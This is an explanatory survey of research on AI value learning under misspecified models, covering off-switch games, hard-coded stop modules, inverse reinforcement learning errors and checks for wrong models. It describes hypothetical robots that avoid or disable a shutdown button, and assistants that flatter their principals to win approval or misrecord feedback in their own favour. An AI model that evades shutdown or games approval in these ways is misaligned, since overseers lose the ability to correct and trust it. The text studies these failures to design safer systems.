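Carey also calculated how much a wrong model could lower the average result, using the robot whose sign error makes the risky action always look best. The error affects 10% of robots, and in half of all games the risky action is worth −50 instead of 2. So in 5% of games a faulty robot loses 50 regardless of its orders, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

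A stop button that the robot is free to ignore changes nothing, because the faulty robot never sees a reason to stop. With the hard-coded rule, the principal can first order the safe action and then order any robot that disobeys to stop. The 90% of robots without the error earn 1 from the safe action and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation where the principal can stop it. Carey considers a version in which the robot can take a different route. The faulty robot takes it because it expects the principal to press the button by mistake occasionally. The principal again loses 50 in 5% of games.

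Carey tried two ways of changing the robot's rewards to prevent this. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes every robot shut down, including the ones that work properly, so the game has no value. The second gives the robot the same reward for shutting down that it expected from carrying on. The robot then has no strong preference, so very small differences in reward decide what it does. It can still be stopped if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but if it can gain a little by using the button's parts for something else, it does so and can no longer be stopped.

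Carey concludes that the stop should be a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify. Even if the designers have made mistakes in the prior, the reward or the list of actions, the module should override the rest of the system, and the system should have a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system but does not describe one.

A later paper by Benavoli and colleagues reaches a similar result in a different way. It gives lexical priority to shutdown instructions, so obeying one counts for more than any amount of success at the task. Carey's faulty robot would then stop when told to, whether it valued the risky action at 54 or at 54 million. Without such an instruction, the robot prefers to stay on, so it has no reason to shut itself down.

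However, Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this priority is hard to learn from data about preferences. The robot would also need to recognize what counts as an instruction and as evading one. If it learned these from a misspecified model, it could still get them wrong.

### A broad prior or a separate stop

Russell proposes to address misspecification by starting from a weak prior that doesn't exclude the true values. This would help a great deal if designers could achieve it. Even if the assistant initially gave harm a probability of one in 10²⁰, eleven independent stop orders would lead it to consider harm more likely than not. Ordinary evidence would also help, since in the long run it favours a true model over every false one that predicts differently, so the number of orders needed would not keep growing as it did for the shop assistant. The finding that superfluous features make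 robots more obedient also supports this approach.

Carey objects that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations. The approximations would need to be free of serious errors and let the system learn everything important in every future situation. A broad prior over θ would not have helped the robot with the sign error, because the mistake was in the formula that turned θ into values. Similarly, a learner whose prior covers every possible set of values can still be wrong about how people's values show in their behaviour.

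A separate stop relies on far fewer assumptions. It works whatever the assistant believes, as long as the module works and the assistant can't get around it. The proof for the off-switch game also supports such a stop, because deferring to a principal who makes no mistakes benefits that principal even if the robot sees no reason to defer. It therefore makes sense to build in deference rather than rely on the robot's beliefs to produce it.

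An assistant that always obeys also obeys mistaken orders. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, a principal who errs 1% of the time loses about 0.4 per booking to such orders, slightly less than the 0.5 gained by asking. Obedience also helps only if the principal notices the problem in time, and Garber and colleagues' example shows that even a rational principal may lack the information to decide well.

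The separate stop is the better safeguard for a learner that may be misspecified, because a broad prior fails precisely when the designers have overlooked something. A broad prior is still worth having, since it makes the stop necessary less often and lets the assistant learn from being stopped. Without a broad prior, the stop may prevent today's purchase but leave the assistant's beliefs almost unchanged.

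## How far the best-fitting preferences can lie from the true ones

Settling on a wrong model matters only if it leads to bad actions. The overconfident cook lost little by misjudging how much its principal cared about quality. Other learners do much worse because they get the direction of a preference wrong.

### A learner that sees only speed

Suppose the household assistant also books taxis, and the principal rates every ride. The rating is the ride's speed plus twice its safety, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Faster rides tend to be more dangerous, so speed and safety have a correlation of −0.8. The assistant's models leave out safety and assume that

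rating = w × speed + noise.

The best-fitting w is the covariance of the ratings with speed, divided by the variance of speed, which is 1. Speed itself contributes 1 to the covariance and safety contributes 2 × (−0.8), so

w = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

The principal likes speed, but the assistant concludes that the principal dislikes it. Berk's theorem implies that more ratings only make the assistant more certain of this false conclusion. Economists call this error omitted-variable bias, and Esponda and Pouzo count it among the biases that give people wrong models.

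The false belief is useful while the correlation lasts. Suppose speed and safety follow bell curves and the assistant chooses between two taxis. It books the slower one, which is usually safer, and the ride is rated 0.34 higher on average than a ride in a taxi picked at random. An assistant with the true weight on speed but no weight on safety would book the faster taxi, and the ride would be rated 0.34 lower on average than a random pick.

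Then new rules make all taxis equally safe. Only speed now affects the ratings, so the assistant picks the worse taxi every time. The new ratings raise its estimate of w, but the assistant gives the old ratings equal weight. After 1,000 rides under the old rules, it needs about 600 under the new rules before its estimate rises above zero, even if the speeds it sees vary as much as before.

The assistant could not have detected its error from the old ratings. At any given speed, they really did average −0.6 times the speed. If the assistant also estimated the size of the noise, its model had a KL divergence of zero on the data it saw, even though its weight had the wrong sign.

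### What a learner can leave out

The principal valued safety. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how leaving out details of a person's situation or habits can be just as misleading.

A learner may be wrong about the person's options. If it wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid that action. It may also be wrong about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that assumes they remember them infers that they like resetting passwords.

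Biases cause similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does it, the learner attributes all her behavior to random errors, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

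Long-term plans are hard to infer for a different reason. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that assumes they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner whose model includes the goal could predict better, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that small mistakes about how the person pursues it can cancel this advantage.

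For example, if the first learner gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day, its log-loss over the 100 days is 5.6 nats. If the second learner is right about the goal but gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of only 0.94, its log-loss is 6.2 nats. A Bayesian would then favour the false explanation by about 1.8 to 1 after one project, and by about 350 to 1 after ten such projects.

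Inferring the goal correctly may not help a learner predict the details of the work. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that it would, but they give a counterexample from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner could focus on the predictions that depend most on the person's values, such as what happens on day 100.

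### Wrong assumptions about the options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice, even though a cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf.

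If the shopper sees only the flashy pack, buying it is no evidence of the shopper's tastes, because the purchase has probability 1 under every preference model. A robot that thinks the shopper compared it with the plain pack treats the purchase as evidence of a preference. Suppose one model values the flashy pack at 1 and the plain one at 0, and another reverses these values. Under the noisily rational rule with β = 1, each purchase multiplies the robot's odds for the first model by about 2.7. Starting from even odds, they reach about 150 to 1 after five purchases.

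In the experiments, simulated people showed a robot routes across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. The robot knew the goal's value and had to infer how much the person minded lava and long routes. Each person showed the best route among those they considered. The robot interpreted this route twice, once assuming the set of routes the person had actually considered and once assuming a wrong set, and planned a route from each interpretation. Regret is the number of points, measured by the person's true values, that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. The table gives averages over 24 runs of each kind. The best route in the table is the best of all the routes that either the person or the robot considered.

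| Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Did the person consider the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most errors did not change how well the robot did. The average of 2.059 comes from a few large failures, the worst of which lowered the robot's score by 24.7 points. These failures happen when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person considers two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has even less lava, so the robot concludes that the person likes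 lava and long routes.

The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Suppose the person would pick the same route from either of two sets of options, and each set is equally likely to be the real one. The robot's loss from mistaking the first set for the second equals its gain from the reverse mistake, so its average regret is zero. A mistake can help because it may make the robot more confident in the true values than the evidence justifies. The losses and gains don't cancel if the robot always errs in the same direction.

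In a fifth grid, the person had a more natural bias and considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava to the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected the better route, and it lost 0.666 points.

Freedman and colleagues advise designers to assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the disasters less likely. Milli and colleagues give similar advice about features. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed too many options, and the fourth row of the table shows that such errors also do harm.

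### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of a person may not lead to nearly correct values. For any model of how people act and any fixed set of observed actions from a continuous range, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, whose most likely actions are the observed ones, and whose values the learner gets badly wrong.

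In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner sees the single action 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is near 0, the person greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around 1. If this range is narrow enough, this error hardly affects the KL divergence between the person and the model, yet the true θ may be near 0.

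Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the quirk has to match the observed actions exactly. The case also depends on having few observations. Someone with this quirk would rarely choose an action in the narrow range, so a longer record of their choices would usually reveal the true θ.

They also proved a more hopeful result. It requires the log-probability of every action, plotted against the values being inferred, to form a single hump that curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then

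average of (inferred value − true value)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The divergence measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from what the model predicts for someone with the true values. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Under this condition, making chocolate better should not make someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla. The condition sounds natural but can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

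They also bounded the divergence for people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions, but the bound is very loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grids, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a divergence of up to 750 nats.

Their experiments produced much smaller errors than these bounds suggest. In simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, smaller biases led to smaller errors in the inferred values. Ten real players of the landing game tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. The learner's error shrank steadily as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. However, the learner had to infer only one number in each task, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not confuse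 one preference with another.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more damage to reward inference than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes the person saw both rewards concludes that the nearby one can't be much worse.

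### Which models of behaviour tolerate errors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which errors a learner can make about a person's behaviour and still be certain of inferring equivalent values, given unlimited data. They counted values as equivalent if the same behaviour is best under both the inferred and the true values or, by a stricter standard, if both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. The table compares three common assumptions. A person who maximises causal entropy balances reward against keeping their actions random.

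| Assumption about the person | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximises causal entropy | Some, but hard to describe | Wrong weight on randomness only |

The noisily rational model is therefore the most tolerant of the three. But all three fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate supposed at the time that a small error of this kind would lead to similar, if not identical, values.

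Skalse and Abate showed in their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), that nothing guarantees this. They measured the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0, when both rank all behaviour identically, to 1, when one reverses the other's ranking. Unrelated values are about 0.5 apart. They found that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred and true values.

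Suppose someone gets 990 points for entering the kitchen and loses 1,000 one step later. If their discount factor is 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 on arrival, so the two cancel and the kitchen reward doesn't affect their behaviour. A learner that assumes this discount factor can therefore add the reward to its inferred values without changing how well they fit. But if the true factor is 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 on arrival, and each visit brings a net gain of 10. Scaling up both amounts in proportion can make this gain arbitrarily large.

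They also proved that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to arbitrary small changes in what the principal does. If the principal prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 and β = 1, they choose tea 50.025% of the time. If they preferred coffee by the same amount, they would choose tea 49.975% of the time. A change of 0.05 percentage points in how often they choose tea therefore reverses the inferred ranking.

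Having the learner infer how people behave at the same time as what they value may not prevent such errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this approach always allows degenerate solutions if the learner favours explanations that are simple overall.

### Why the theorems disagree

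Hong and colleagues reach a hopeful conclusion and Skalse and Abate a gloomy one partly because they measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues measure how far the inferred numbers are from the true ones. If someone prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 and the learner infers that they prefer coffee by 0.001, the error is tiny by this measure. It is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores how strong the preferences are. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure treats doubling all the values as a large error, although doubling them changes no decision.

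They also allow any values, while Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of values fits best. If a learner knew that no single reward exceeded 10 points, it could not attribute payments of 1,000 to the kitchen, and the profit per visit would be at most about 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible values might remove some of their counterexamples, but the restricted set must still contain the true values.

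The taxi example is consistent with the hopeful theorem, even though the assistant's model fitted perfectly and still had the wrong sign, because the theorem concerns how well the model predicts when it is given the true values. With the true weight of 1 on speed, the assistant's predictions would miss by 1.6 times the speed. Since the noise has a variance of 1.44, the divergence is 1.6² ÷ (2 × 1.44), or 0.89 nats per rating, which is very large. With the average curvature, 1/1.44, as c, the bound on the squared error is 2.56, which equals the actual squared error, (1 − (−0.6))².

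A designer therefore can't apply the theorem just by checking that the learner predicts well. They would need to compare its model with people whose values they already know. Hong and colleagues could do this because they themselves had set the games' goals.

### When the evidence dries up

All these results take the data as given. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) shows another way a learner can go wrong if it gathers less evidence as it becomes more confident. In one example, people judge the safety of a new product partly by watching others buy it, and slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks. They would learn the product's real safety if they judged that willingness correctly. Instead, everyone eventually becomes confident that the product has the highest possible level of safety, however safe it really is.

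In another example, someone has to pay for feedback about their own ability and slightly distorts that feedback in their own favour. They end up drastically overconfident, however small the cost and the distortion are.

In a version of the second example, the assistant asks whether the principal is happy with its work, and the principal is not. Careful questions get accurate answers 60% of the time, so 40% of the answers are favourable. The assistant also records 2% of unfavourable answers as favourable, which raises the recorded favourable share to 41.2%. Most recorded answers are still unfavourable, so the assistant's belief moves towards the truth.

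But careful questions take the principal's time, so the assistant asks less carefully as it becomes surer, and the accuracy of the answers falls towards 50%. Once the accuracy is below about 51%, more than half of the recorded answers are favourable. If the assistant is nearly sure that the principal is unhappy, these answers push it away from the truth. If it is nearly sure that the principal is happy, they make it surer still. So it can settle only on the belief that the principal is happy. A smaller recording error does not prevent this, but the assistant has to be more confident before it happens.

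KL divergence is too coarse to detect the problem, because an assistant that was completely certain would learn nothing from its questions and both models would fit equally well. Frick and colleagues instead track the odds raised to a small power, as Fudenberg and colleagues do in their stability proof.

Frick and colleagues contrast their result with one by Bohren and Hauser, who showed in 2021 that small errors do little harm in settings where learning doesn't slow down in this way. One exception is a setting that Frick and colleagues studied in 2020, where people watch one another and are slightly wrong about each other's tastes. Learning doesn't slow down there, but they still found a similar breakdown. They also found that the group is more robust when people have less to learn about.

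Researchers have since found more cases of this fragility. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people see only some of their predecessors' choices and are slightly wrong about which ones are shown. They treat a missing choice as proof that the predecessor chose a particular option, and they make this mistake often enough to stop the group from learning the truth.

Jin shows that an arbitrarily small misspecification can also change which of several explanations a single learner comes to believe, even if its actions do not affect the data. For example, this could happen if a slight error makes a more complicated explanation fit slightly better than a simpler one. The odds for the simpler explanation would otherwise grow with the square root of the number of observations, but an advantage of 0.001 nats per observation for the more complicated one would outweigh that growth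 after roughly 4,200 observations.

The assistant that asks about its own work can fix this simply by continuing to ask careful questions, however sure it is. When answers are 60% accurate, the recorded answers favour the truth as long as the assistant misrecords fewer than one in six unfavourable answers.

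## Whether a learner can discover that all its models are wrong

Bayes' rule compares the models in a class only with one another, so it can show that one predicts better than the rest, but not that they all predict badly. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, note that a Bayesian agent starts out certain that one of its models is exactly true. The scientist who uses the agent is less certain and can check whether any of its models fits the data. A value learner that works alone needs some way to make this check itself.

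### Adding "none of the above"

An obvious remedy is to give the learner one more hypothesis, that all its other models are wrong. Gelman and Shalizi object that the learner would then have to assign a probability to its data if none of those models is true, and that the probability it assigns can change the posterior a great deal.

In the approval model, the best-fitting θ is 0.56 when approval rates are 60% for agreement and 80% for honesty, and honest corrections are forced in 10% of rounds. Suppose the designers add a "none of the above" hypothesis, which gives approval a probability of one half in every round. The 0.56 model predicts the replies better by about 0.007 nats a round, so after 1,000 rounds the evidence typically favours it by about 1,400 to 1, even though "none of the above" is the correct answer.

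### Checking predictions against the data

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks instead. The learner draws a model from its posterior, uses it to simulate a data set as large as the real one, and repeats this many times. It then picks a summary of the data, such as the number of approvals, and counts how often the simulated summary is at least as extreme as the real one. A count near zero means that the real data would be very surprising if the learner's models were right.

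Such a check can reject a model before anyone has thought of a better one. Gelman and colleagues modelled how income affects voting in American states and assumed the effect was equally strong in all of them. Graphs of the data against the fitted model showed that it wasn't. They then let the effect vary by state and found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut.

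An assistant that always agrees with its principal gets exactly the approval it predicts, so any check on its data can fail only by chance, however long the record. If it instead gives honest corrections in 10% of rounds, it predicts that 44% of them will be approved, but 80% are. Over 200 rounds, the principal would typically approve 16 of the 20 corrections. If θ really were 0.56, making the 44% prediction correct, the chance of 16 or more approvals would be about one in 900.

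A badly chosen summary of the data would hide this. The number of replies that count in favour of agreeing matches the prediction exactly, because the assistant fits θ to that number. Total approval reveals the error only slightly better, at 62% against a predicted 55%, a gap of about two standard deviations after 200 rounds. Designers therefore need some idea of where the error might be to choose a useful summary. Gelman and Shalizi advise looking for the particular errors that would undermine the conclusions one cares about. They add that passing a test means little unless the test would probably have caught the error.

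One can also measure the misfit by comparing the assistant's best model with a rival that has the true rates. The true rates outpredict the 0.56 model by 0.0033 nats in an ordinary round and by 0.272 nats in an honest one, so the average lead per round is

0.9 × 0.0033 + 0.1 × 0.272 = 0.030 nats.

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 requires ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of evidence, which takes about 230 rounds. Only 23 of those rounds are honest trials, but they supply nine tenths of the evidence. A rival that had to estimate both rates from uniform priors would need about 280 rounds. If the designers had included the true rates in the class with a prior probability of one in 1,000, Bayes' rule would have made them as probable as the 0.56 model after the same 230 rounds. The check is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the rival.

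A model can fail a check because of an error too small to matter. Gelman and Shalizi write that, with enough data, an analyst could reject any model now in use in the social sciences. Suppose a model predicts 60% approval and the true rate is 61%. The error would hardly ever change a decision, but after about 33,000 rounds the data would favor the true rate over the model's prediction by 1,000 to 1. A learner that shut down after any failed check would eventually shut down over a harmless error.

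In Gelman and Shalizi's account, a statistician whose model fails a check studies how it failed and then invents a better one. A value learner may not be able to do this, so its designers also have to decide what should happen when a check fails. For example, the learner could hand control to the principal, or a separately built mechanism could stop it.

Designers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) does this with reward models, which are trained to score answers by how much people would like them. The method uses the reward model to guide a search for answers that it scores wrongly. Further training on such failures made the reward models more robust, on average, to four kinds of altered text. The search still needs an independent standard for deciding which scores are wrong.

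### Testing for missing features

Milli and colleagues designed a way for a robot that learns from orders to check whether its model lacks a feature the principal cares about. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. After each order, it estimates the principal's weights from that order alone and works out whether it would have chosen the same action. If it estimates them by maximum likelihood, its choice matches any order that would be best under some possible weights. If its choices differ from the orders more than very occasionally, its model probably lacks such a feature, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates.

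In the simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were. The test depends on a property of maximum likelihood. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple test would work for a fully Bayesian robot, because its prior can make it disagree with an order even when no feature is missing.

The test would work for the robot that describes tea only by its strength, because every order for medium tea counts as a disagreement. But it would not help the assistant that books taxis and knows only about speed, if the choice is always between two taxis. An order for the faster taxi fits a liking for speed, and an order for the slower one fits a dislike of it. Because each order taken alone fits one of these preferences, the assistant would pass with a perfect score even though its models leave out safety. With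 three taxis, an order for the one of medium speed would count as a disagreement.

Carey objects that the robot may also misunderstand what the principal is doing. Suppose the principal always chooses the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat both as the same action. The robot predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. When it starts acting for itself, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently. The same objection applies to predictive checks, since the learner compares its predictions with data it has already sorted into its own categories.

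### Learning less from what the robot cannot explain

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues describe a robot that treats high noise in a person's choices as a sign that all its hypotheses about the person's values may be wrong. Most learners assume a fixed noise level, but this robot infers the noise together with the values. If every hypothesis needs a lot of noise to account for what the person did, the robot has low confidence in all of them and changes its estimates less. If it is sure that none of them explains a correction, it doesn't change its estimates at all.

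Twelve people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

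The method failed when a known feature varied with an unknown one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. The method also produced false alarms when people were supposed to keep the cup near the table. They lowered it gradually, but by the robot's measure they should have lowered it at once, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature.

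In another study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its behaviour stayed closer to what they wanted if it inferred its confidence than if it assumed a fixed noise level. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes when the robot inferred its confidence, but they did not rate it as better at completing the task, which makes sense because it still couldn't learn the missing preference.

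Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing value from a wrong assumption about how people behave. This limitation could greatly affect whether a robot defers. Suppose the principal orders medium tea ten evenings in a row, and the robot knows only about strength. The best explanation its models allow is that the principal has no preference and picks one of the three strengths at random. A predictive check would show that this explanation fits poorly, because random choice would produce ten orders for medium tea only once in 59,049 times. But a robot that accepted the explanation would see the principal as unreliable and have less reason to defer. Low confidence therefore makes the robot safer only if its designers treat it as a sign of wrong models rather than of a mistaken principal.

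### Switching to a better model class

A learner could also compare its whole model class with an alternative. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a learner that uses one class at a time and tracks the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival class divided by their probability under the current class. The learner switches to the rival class when this ratio passes a fixed threshold. It doesn't average over the two classes, because Ba considers it unrealistic to expect people to assign probabilities to every possible view of the world.

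If 10% of rounds were honest trials, such an assistant would abandon the single number θ for a rival with the true rates. It would typically take 230 rounds to reach a threshold of 1,000 and about 460 to reach a threshold of a million.

But a wrong class can survive against every rival, including the truth, if it leads to stable behaviour whose results it predicts perfectly. Suppose the assistant allows θ to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probabilities, and always agrees. The 0.6 model then predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does. Since it has a prior probability of 1/4,

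probability of the data under the class ≥ 1/4 × probability of the data under the truth.

The truth can therefore never lead by more than 4 to 1, however long the assistant keeps agreeing. A false rival might lead by more through luck, but the chance that it ever leads the truth by k to 1 is at most 1/k. To reach a threshold of 100, a rival would have to lead the truth by at least 25 to 1, so the chance that the assistant ever switches is at most 4%.

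Ba proved the general version of this result. For a wrong class to survive against any rival, its prior must give the models behind its self-confirming behaviour a total probability greater than 1 divided by the threshold. If the rivals are only slight variations on the current class, the prior can have any spread, but the class's predictions must still be perfect. Otherwise, shifting every prediction slightly towards the truth produces a nearby rival that fits better and eventually replaces the class. A class with imperfect predictions can survive only if the learner restricts the rivals further, for example to straight-line demand curves.

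Ba applied the theory to overconfidence and found it more persistent than underconfidence. The assistant that cooks dinner shows why, if it has only a few levels of effort to choose from. Suppose it is overconfident, thinking its skill is 2 instead of 1, and can choose an effort of 0.5 or 1. It settles on 0.5, where θ = 0.6 explains its ratings perfectly. Now suppose it is underconfident, thinking its skill is 0.5, and can choose an effort of 1 or 1.6. Ratings at an effort of 1 imply that θ is 1.33, so it raises its effort to 1.6. Ratings at 1.6 imply that θ is 1.24, so it goes back to 1. No θ fits both sets of ratings, so the evidence for the truth keeps growing, though it takes about 2,500 evenings to reach 1,000 to 1.

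A low threshold makes it easier to abandon a wrong class of models, but also a correct one. A correct class often has more parameters than a simple false one, so each particular set of parameter values gets less prior probability, and unlucky data can more easily lead the learner to abandon the class. In Ba's example, people who don't fully allow for media bias can replace a correct view of politics with a cruder one that divides the world in two.

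The result also depends on how the learner compares classes. In the *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025), Ba considers a learner that compares the best-fitting member of each class and ignores the priors. Almost every class then has some rival that the learner would switch to. A rival that contains every possible distribution fits the chance patterns in the data at least as well as any other class, and its advantage eventually passes any threshold, so the learner would abandon even a true class for it. Whichever method it uses, the learner compares only the classes it has, so someone must still supply a good rival.

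### Which errors survive small changes

A company might instead try variations on its assistant in many households and keep the versions that do best. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) analyses an evolutionary model of this kind of process. Each generation learns from the previous generation's data, a few members adopt a wider model class, and the classes that lead to better results become more common.

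They found that self-confirming behaviour can survive any such change. If every assistant agrees with its principal and correctly predicts 60% approval, a wider class of models cannot fit the data better. Errors that produce wrong predictions can also survive a small change. Suppose an assistant considers only θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1 and always agrees. Adding θ = 0.65 improves the fit, but agreeing is still the best choice under that value, so the assistant's behaviour stays the same.

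A larger change is to drop one assumption and keep the others. With some honest trials in the data, an assistant that no longer assumed the two approval rates add up to 1 would discover that honesty earns approval 80% of the time, and this version would spread. But dropping an assumption can make results worse if another one is still wrong. The overconfident cook, for example, did worse by learning θ than if it had kept its correct initial belief. Among cooks that were certain of that belief, a version that could learn θ would die out. Choosing versions by their results prevents this damage but doesn't correct the wrong belief about skill.

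A new version that does no better itself can also help, because its actions may produce data that lead the others to a better action, if that action already looked as good to them as their usual one. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that wrong beliefs last longer in closed groups whose members all have the same preferences, because varied preferences produce evidence about more actions. This favours pooling data from different households, although a company that did so would have to measure results by what principals really value. If it kept the versions with the highest approval, it would also keep those that had learned to win approval without providing what principals value.

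### Growing more cautious as the fit gets worse

A learner that can't find a better model might at least act more carefully. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but doesn't fully trust any of its models. For each model q, it values an action at

the minimum over p of [average value under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence between p and q].

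The agent then averages these figures over its posterior. This works as if an opponent could distort each model's predictions but faced a penalty that grew with the size of the distortion. When λ is near zero, the penalty rules out distortion and the agent maximizes expected value. When λ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst. Lanzani lets λ rise when the models fit past data poorly and fall when they fit it well.

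The long-run result depends on how harshly the agent judges its models. If a lenient agent's behavior settles down, it reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium, like an ordinary misspecified Bayesian. A very demanding agent treats early failures as proof that its models are useless and ends up choosing the action with the best worst-case result. Lanzani proved that only one kind of agent, which judges its models by a likelihood ratio, always does at least as well in the long run as the best guaranteed result and also has no regret if its model class is correct.

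This would help the assistant whose principal is hard to please, which never stayed silent although silence was better than either reply. Score an approval as 1 and a disapproval as 0, and suppose that silence earns a certain 0.45. At θ = 0.5, an ordinary Bayesian values either reply at 0.5. Under Lanzani's rule, the value is

−(1/λ) × ln(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−λ)),

which falls below 0.45 when λ is above about 0.4. The best mix of replies leaves a misfit of 0.063 nats a round, so the assistant has a lasting reason to be cautious.

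The assistant may not stay silent permanently, though. Silence has the result it expects, so its models start to look reliable again, λ falls, and it goes back to replying. Lanzani finds the same pattern in monetary policy. A central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects it understands, gains confidence, tries a more aggressive policy, and returns to the conservative one when its models fail.

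Caution can't help an assistant that always agrees and always gets the 60% approval it predicts. Its models fit the data perfectly, so λ falls and it trusts them more. Lanzani's agent also knows how good each outcome is and is unsure only about which one will follow. A value learner may be wrong about how good the outcomes are, so the assistant that thinks its principal dislikes speed would prepare for the worst by guarding against fast taxis.

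### Widening the class

These methods would matter less if the learner started with a class of models large enough to include the true one. In the approval model, allowing two separate rates is enough, provided the assistant keeps trying both actions. When nobody knows what is missing, a designer could add many more features and rules of behaviour.

A learner with a wider class of hypotheses may be wrong less often, but its remaining errors are harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues call this difficulty a fundamental problem, because a large class nearly always contains some hypothesis that fits the latest observation. Only plentiful and varied data can show that no single hypothesis fits all the observations.

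A prior that looks broad can also lead the learner away from the truth. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, consider a learner that estimates an unknown distribution over the whole numbers, such as how many items a principal buys each day, with no upper limit. One kind of prior, called tail-free, first draws the probability of 0, then draws the share of the remaining probability that goes to 1, and so on, each independently of the others. With this prior, the learner's beliefs converge on the truth. Adding a hypothesis to the prior, by reserving some probability for one particular distribution, can stop the beliefs from converging on the truth.

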